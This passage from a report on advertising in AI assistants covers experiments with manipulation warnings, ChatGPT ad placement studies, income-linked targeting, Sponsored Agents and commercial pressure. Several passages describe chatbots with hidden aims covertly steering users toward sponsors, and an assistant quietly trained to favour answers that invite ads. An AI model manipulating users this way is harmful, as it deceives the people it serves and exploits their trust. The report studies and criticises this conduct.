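| Lesson plus a writing exercise | 59.3% |
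| Warning that the user could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning had results reliably different from having no dog. The difference was clearest in the choice of hotel. Without the dog, half the participants chose the hotel with worse ratings and a higher price, compared with 13% with the dismissable warning. Participants who saw that warning did not report noticing more manipulation afterwards than anyone else.

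Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it are separate outcomes. This fits the book experiment by Werner and colleagues, although the pattern there was the opposite, with many people spotting the steering and still going along with it. However, the flags may understate what people noticed, because someone who has just watched a dog bark at a message has little reason to flag it again.

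The warnings also weren't very accurate. The detector agreed with the script 92% of the time when the researchers selected it, but only about 80% of the time during the experiment. People in the dismissable condition saw about 13 warnings each, about four of them on turns with no scripted manipulation. The dog may therefore have made people warier of the chatbot in general. The results count only the manipulative suggestions, so they don't show whether people also turned down more of the good ones.

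A larger experiment supports this. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. For some of them, the screen highlighted manipulative wording, named the tactic and explained whose interest it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of people who saw no explanations. The chatbot gave personal advice and sold nothing, so the figure may not apply to shopping, but the effect is much larger than that of the "Sponsored" label on book choices.

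Whether users read the warning also depends on where it appears. In early interviews with 12 people, Smith and colleagues found that users opened notes attached to a message but rarely looked at a panel beside the chat.

All of these tools must read the user's conversations, which may include health or money problems. AI Watchdog's detector ran on the researchers' server. Running a detector on the user's phone would keep the conversation private, but Heineking and colleagues caution that phones may not be powerful enough for the detectors that work best. The simple word-checking detector needs far less computing power, but it missed 57% of the covert, factual ads from newer models.

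## What ads in working assistants look like

Researchers wrote nearly all the embedded ads in the experiments described so far. The companies that run the largest assistants describe a more cautious design, in which ads are labelled and kept separate from the answer. Outsiders have confirmed that ChatGPT's ads appear below its answers, as OpenAI says, but confirming that the answers are independent of the ads is much harder.

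### What the companies sell

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it promises that ads do not influence answers and that every ad is labelled and visually separate from the unpaid text. Only adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan see ads, and Free users can turn them off in exchange for fewer daily messages. By the end of August, ads were available in more than 40 countries, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

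Qiu and Mei compared the official documents of several companies as of May 2026. The table combines their findings with OpenAI's later statements.

| Assistant | Commercial content | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads | Below the answer |
| Microsoft Copilot | A block of ads with an introduction that Microsoft calls an "ad voice" | Below the answer |
| Google AI Overviews | Search and shopping ads | Above, below or, in some countries, within the overview |
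| Perplexity | Product cards that advertisers cannot pay to appear in | Among the results |
| Meta AI | Shopping suggestions, with no disclosed paid placement | In the chat, though chats can also shape ads elsewhere on Meta's platforms |
| Claude | None | Nowhere |

Google was still running ads in its AI search results in the autumn. Southern (2026), in *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics*, reported new counts in November for AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results, and for AI Mode, its conversational search. In January, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its separate Gemini app, according to Goldman (2026), in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*. In May, Qiu and Mei found no official description of ads in the app.

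Perplexity has reportedly withdrawn its sponsored follow-up questions. Anthropic's commitment for Claude covers both formats, ruling out sponsored links beside a conversation, advertiser influence on answers, and unrequested product placements.

Copilot's ad voice, which explains how the ads relate to the conversation, is probably the closest of these formats to an embedded ad. Below the answer to the beginner's question about shoes, it might say, "Since you plan to run two or three times a week, here is a shoe with light cushioning." The answer stays the same, but this introduction makes the sponsor's offer sound like a response to what the user said, much as the "logical bridges" in the NaiAD collection do. An experiment could easily test whether the same ads persuade more people with the introduction than without it.

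Google's ads within an overview are also close to the boundary between adjacent ads and ads inside the answer. A separate, marked unit still counts as adjacent when parts of the overview appear above and below it, but someone scrolling quickly on a phone may take it for part of the overview.

### Counting ads from outside

SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing tools, tested ChatGPT in the United States on 23 July with 50,006 commercial prompts, about 2,500 in each of 20 subject areas (Deda, 2026, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*). The company recorded every answer, the sources it cited and any ad that appeared.

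In SE Ranking's study, ChatGPT showed an ad on 12,974 of the prompts, or 25.94%. Every ad appeared below the answer and contained a single offer, with no competitor beside it. One of SE Ranking's products tracks ads in ChatGPT, so the company has an interest in the subject, but anyone with a free account can check where the ads appear.

Other counts are much lower. Evertune's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* gives its result in the title, and Rijo (2026) reports in *Retail took 39% of ChatGPT ads on 24% of US queries* that the data firm Adthena found ads on 4.47% of US queries. These figures can be consistent if the samples differ. OpenAI told AdExchanger that around 20% of questions have direct commercial intent. If 26% of those questions had an ad and no others did, about 5% of all questions would have one, which is close to Adthena's figure.

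About one ad in seven (14.35%) was off topic. SE Ranking measured how similar each ad was in meaning to its prompt, and counted it as off topic if the similarity was within the range typical of randomly paired ads and prompts. For example, a request for dating apps for a serious relationship drew an ad for Quince, a clothing retailer. A manual check found other ads that passed this test but didn't suit the request, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

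The off-topic ads were concentrated in a few subjects. They made up more than half of the ads on relationships and on news and politics, compared with 4% in travel and 5% in healthcare. An ad for clothes under a question about dating is easy to recognise as an ad and unlikely to sway a decision about dating apps. Ads that closely fit the question matter more for manipulation, and in this sample they included most of the healthcare ads.

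### The rule about sensitive topics

When OpenAI launched the test in February, it said ads would not be eligible to appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. In SE Ranking's July sample, 28.7% of healthcare prompts and 28.8% of prompts on news and politics had an ad. SE Ranking had previously found ads on 2.6% of healthcare prompts and 6.8% of news and politics prompts in Google's AI Mode.

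This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its rule. All the prompts were commercial, and many of the news prompts were about newspaper or newsletter subscriptions, which are not especially sensitive. OpenAI had also described the restriction as applying during the test, and it has since changed its policy. Southern (2026) reported on 12 August, in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, that the company permitted some ads in both areas and had changed its rules four times since March. By the summer, a user who relied on the February announcement would have been wrong about where to expect ads.

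OpenAI's promise to keep ads out of answers has lasted longer, and the company repeated it in August. But it is also a company policy that OpenAI could revise.

### More ads for poorer neighbourhoods

The most careful independent study so far, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, examined who sees the ads. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published it on 5 August 2026. They used neighbourhood characteristics to create 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the accounts held more than 127,000 conversations based on 335 prompts and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. That is just under three ads per 100 conversations.

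The ads were clearly separate from the text of the answers, which supports what SE Ranking found using a different method. Most promoted a company rather than a particular product. Retailers and information companies together accounted for about 57% of the ads.

Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive ads. For each additional $1,000 of median household income, the odds of receiving an ad were multiplied by 0.98. This sounds negligible, but it accumulates:

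0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

If the pattern holds across the whole range, the odds for an account representing an income of $100,000 would be about 36% of the odds for one representing $50,000. The published figure is rounded, so the true percentage could be anywhere from about 28% to 47%, before allowing for sampling error.

The researchers could not say why this happened. Advertisers might target certain areas, or the ad system might have learned that some accounts are worth more to advertisers. Because income varies only between accounts, the comparison has a sample of 91 accounts, not 127,000 independent observations. The researchers found no significant relationship between race and ads, but cautioned that the sample was too small for firm conclusions. Three of the four have since discussed who sees the ads in a Brookings Institution article, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*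 (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026).

Users on Plus, Pro and the business plans see no ads, so any harm the ads do falls on people who use the Free plan or the low-cost Go plan, even when the ads are outside the answer.

### Checking an answer's independence

A screenshot shows where an ad sits, but an outsider could show that an answer is independent of the ads only by comparing it with the answer the assistant would have given without them.

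One of SE Ranking's results seems to support OpenAI's promise. The answer cited the advertiser's website in only 3.63% of cases and mentioned the brand in only 4.44%, so advertisers are not buying a regular place in the answer above their ad. But these figures don't rule out a smaller influence, because nobody knows how often the same brands would have appeared without the ads. An answer can also help a sponsor without naming it, by criticizing a rival.

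For a better test, a researcher could submit the same prompt many times and compare the answers shown with an ad to those shown without one, since a prompt can draw an ad in one session and none in the next. If ChatGPT named the advertiser in 4% of answers without its ad and 6% of those with it, about 1,900 answers of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference.

Even this test would not be conclusive. If it found a difference, the answer might have influenced the choice of ad, because the ad system could choose Merrow's card when an answer happens to mention Merrow. If it found no difference, that would rule out only an influence that depends on the ad being shown. A model that had learned in training to favour big advertisers would favour them in both sets of answers. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, similarly argues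 that users cannot audit answers for subtle changes because they cannot see the training data or the fine-tuning process.

Qiu and Mei want auditors or users to be able to identify a commercial intervention, estimate its effect and contest it. A labelled card makes an ad easy to identify, and a user can contest the ad by dismissing it. Estimating the effect of advertising on the answer requires the company's cooperation. An auditor who could read the model's full input could at least look for instructions about sponsors, and one with access to the training process could look for rewards linked to ad revenue.

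### How ads can change answers indirectly

Advertising can affect an assistant's answers even if the provider favours no sponsor. *AdsWorldEngine* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Microsoft researchers built to choose ads for conversations with an assistant. The system reads the user's message, the earlier conversation and the assistant's answer, then decides whether to show ads and, if so, picks three. The designers want it to show ads when the user is planning a purchase or the answer mentions concrete options, and to show none when the conversation is sensitive or purely informational.

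They also recognise that an ad at a bad moment can damage trust more than a missed opportunity costs. In training, the part of the system that makes the first decision gains 1 point for a correct choice. It loses 1 point if it misses a suitable moment and 2 points if it shows ads at an unsuitable one. If *p* is the probability that the moment is suitable, showing ads has the higher expected score when:

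p − 2(1 − p) > (1 − p) − p

This simplifies to *p* > 0.6, so the system should show ads only when its confidence is above 60%. With equal penalties, the threshold would be 50%. The new system still increased ad coverage by 74% in a live test, and revenue per thousand rose by 22%. A cautious rule can still lead to many more ads if the system gets better at finding moments that meet the threshold.

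A company with such a system has more chances to sell ads when its assistant's answers name more things to buy. An assistant asked how to start running could explain how to build up distance slowly, or it could spend half the answer on shoes, watches and socks. The company could train its assistant to favor the second kind of answer without ever showing the model an ad, and each ad would still appear after an answer it had not influenced.

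There is no evidence that Microsoft or OpenAI has done this, though a label on a card would not reveal it if they had. But dfewer's *Advertising Will Change AI* predicts this kind of change when advertisers become a second group of customers, with more money than the users.

### What a label on the card leaves out

The most serious problem adjacent ads can raise is probably targeting, because OpenAI can match ads to a user's past chats as well as the current one. Advertisers see only totals such as views and clicks, so Merrow can't read what the beginner wrote, but the ad system can still use it to choose when to show Merrow's ad.

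Suppose the beginner told ChatGPT in March about a painful divorce. In May, they ask for weekend ideas, and a card below the answer advertises a running programme for people "starting over". The ad is accurately labelled and nobody has altered the answer, but they may not realise that the earlier conversation led to the ad.

This example is invented, and OpenAI says it has guardrails against narrow targeting. Users can also look up why they saw an ad, delete their ad data and turn off personalisation. How well this protects them depends on how specific the explanations are and how many people read them. In January 2026, before the ads started, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a letter that raised serious privacy concerns about using intimate conversations for targeted advertising. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced the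 move into 31 countries in August, and Rijo reports that personalised targeting was off in the European Economic Area at launch.

Changes in how advertisers pay make targeting more important. In May, OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) introduced bidding per click, and by the end of August most campaigns were bidding either for clicks or for a result such as a sale. A system that learns which conversations lead to sales could learn that lonely or worried people buy more of certain things, even if no advertiser asks to target them.

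An honest answer may also make the card below it more credible, and so more effective. SE Ranking found that one comparison site, BestMoney, accounted for at least 13.56% of the ads in its sample. Someone who has just read an even-handed answer about loans could easily take a comparison site for the next step in their research. But companies often pay such sites for customers, so the user may go from independent advice to a list influenced by those payments.

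ChatGPT's single ad slot could add to this effect, since the user sees only one paid offer. Booking.com had 63% of the travel ads in SE Ranking's sample, and the meal company Hungryroot had 80% of the food and drink ads. The answer above the ad may name alternatives, which limits the problem as long as the answer remains independent. OpenAI has also tested showing several advertisers together.

OpenAI promised in February to label ads "as sponsored", but its August statement says only that they are "clearly labeled", and ChatGPT has reportedly replaced the word "Sponsored" with "Ad". The new wording may be an improvement, because blunter wording helped readers recognise the sponsored news article in Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment. However, a two-letter label is easier to overlook if it is small and grey. OpenAI's promise of a clear label doesn't specify its size, colour or wording, so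 outsiders would have to test each new version on users.

### A conversation with the advertiser

Sponsored Agents extend adjacent advertising into a conversation that users can start by clicking an ad. OpenAI announced on 16 September 2026 that it was testing them with selected advertisers in the United States. Schwartz (2026) reports in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* that users can explain what they need, ask questions and follow a link to the advertiser's website. OpenAI labels this conversation and describes it as separate from both ChatGPT's independent answers and the user's previous conversation.

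After the click, Merrow's agent is more like the chatbots in the choice experiments than like a card. It could learn that the beginner is worried about sore knees and base its whole case for the Glide on that, just as the chatbots in Salvi and colleagues' study told people why a sponsored book suited them.

Those experiments give little reason to think the label will be enough, because disclosing the sponsor's interest did not clearly weaken the chatbots' influence.

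There are also good reasons to expect less harm from Sponsored Agents. The participants in those experiments had come for help with a choice, while a ChatGPT user has to click on an ad first and so is more likely to understand who is talking. If Merrow's agent criticises the Larch One, the user knows that the criticism comes from a rival. The user can also go back to the original conversation and ask whether the agent's claims are true.

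People may forget the label after ten minutes of friendly conversation, especially if the agent looks and sounds like ChatGPT, and experiments could test whether they do. The people who click are likely to be the most interested in the product, so a high sales rate would not show that the agent had persuaded them. A fair test would randomly send some people who click to the agent and others to an ordinary product page, then compare what they bought.

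### Pressure to do more than sell cards

Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports that OpenAI is aiming for $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. At the end of August, its ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. Even if they had earned at that rate from the first day, they would have made only about $0.55 billion by then. To reach the 2026 target, they would have to earn at almost six times the August rate for the remaining four months.

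Some advertisers have been disappointed. SE Ranking ran 48 ads for about two weeks. People saw them more than 97,000 times and clicked 1,263 times, but very few signed up for its product, and the company stopped running them. MediaPost's *Data Reveals ChatGPT Ads Not Performing* (2026) reports that many agencies have not seen the results they expected. OpenAI points to more successful customers, including an online shop that earned three times what it spent over 28 days, but it chose those examples itself.

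A provider with weak results has a reason to look for more persuasive formats. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot that argued for sponsored books had about six times the influence of one that only listed them first. OpenAI plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. That could mean ads that blend into the answers, although OpenAI may have meant only Sponsored Agents.

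However, putting ads inside answers would not fix every cause of poor returns. SE Ranking blames its result mainly on the audience, because the professionals it wants to reach are likely to pay for a plan without ads. A more persuasive ad would not reach them either. The company also ran its campaign before it could use bidding aimed at sign-ups. OpenAI can raise revenue without changing the answers by improving such tools, entering more countries or showing more cards.

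The main commercial argument against embedding ads in answers is that users might leave if they found out. OpenAI calls trust its "North Star" and reported in March that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. This suggests that ad cards don't reduce trust, though the few dismissals could also mean that some people didn't notice the ads. In a survey for Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, 83% of 409 people who use such assistants said they would keep using free versions that carried ads. They were also wary of ads that blur the line between help and promotion, so they may not tolerate embedded ads.

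Competitors can benefit from that wariness. Anthropic and OpenAI both advertised during the Super Bowl. Forrester cites an analysis by the social media monitoring firm Meltwater that found a warmer response to Anthropic's commercials. People commenting online about OpenAI's commercials criticized its plans for ads.

Embedding ads in answers could become profitable even if it drives subscribers away, provided ads bring in enough per free user. As a rough calculation, suppose that 5 of every 100 users pay $240 a year for a subscription and the other 95 each bring in $1 from ads, which is about OpenAI's August rate per weekly user. Subscriptions then earn $1,200 and ads $95. If embedding ads tripled the ad revenue, the company would gain $190, less than the $240 it would lose if one subscriber left. If ads instead brought in $50 per free user, tripling that would add $9,500, and the company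 would still gain $8,300 if all five subscribers left.

The numbers are invented, apart from the $1, and don't account for free users who might also leave. But with ads at $50 each, embedding ads in answers would still pay unless about two-thirds of the free users left. Users' trust therefore gives a provider a strong reason to keep ads out of answers while most of its money comes from subscriptions, but a weaker reason as advertising revenue grows.
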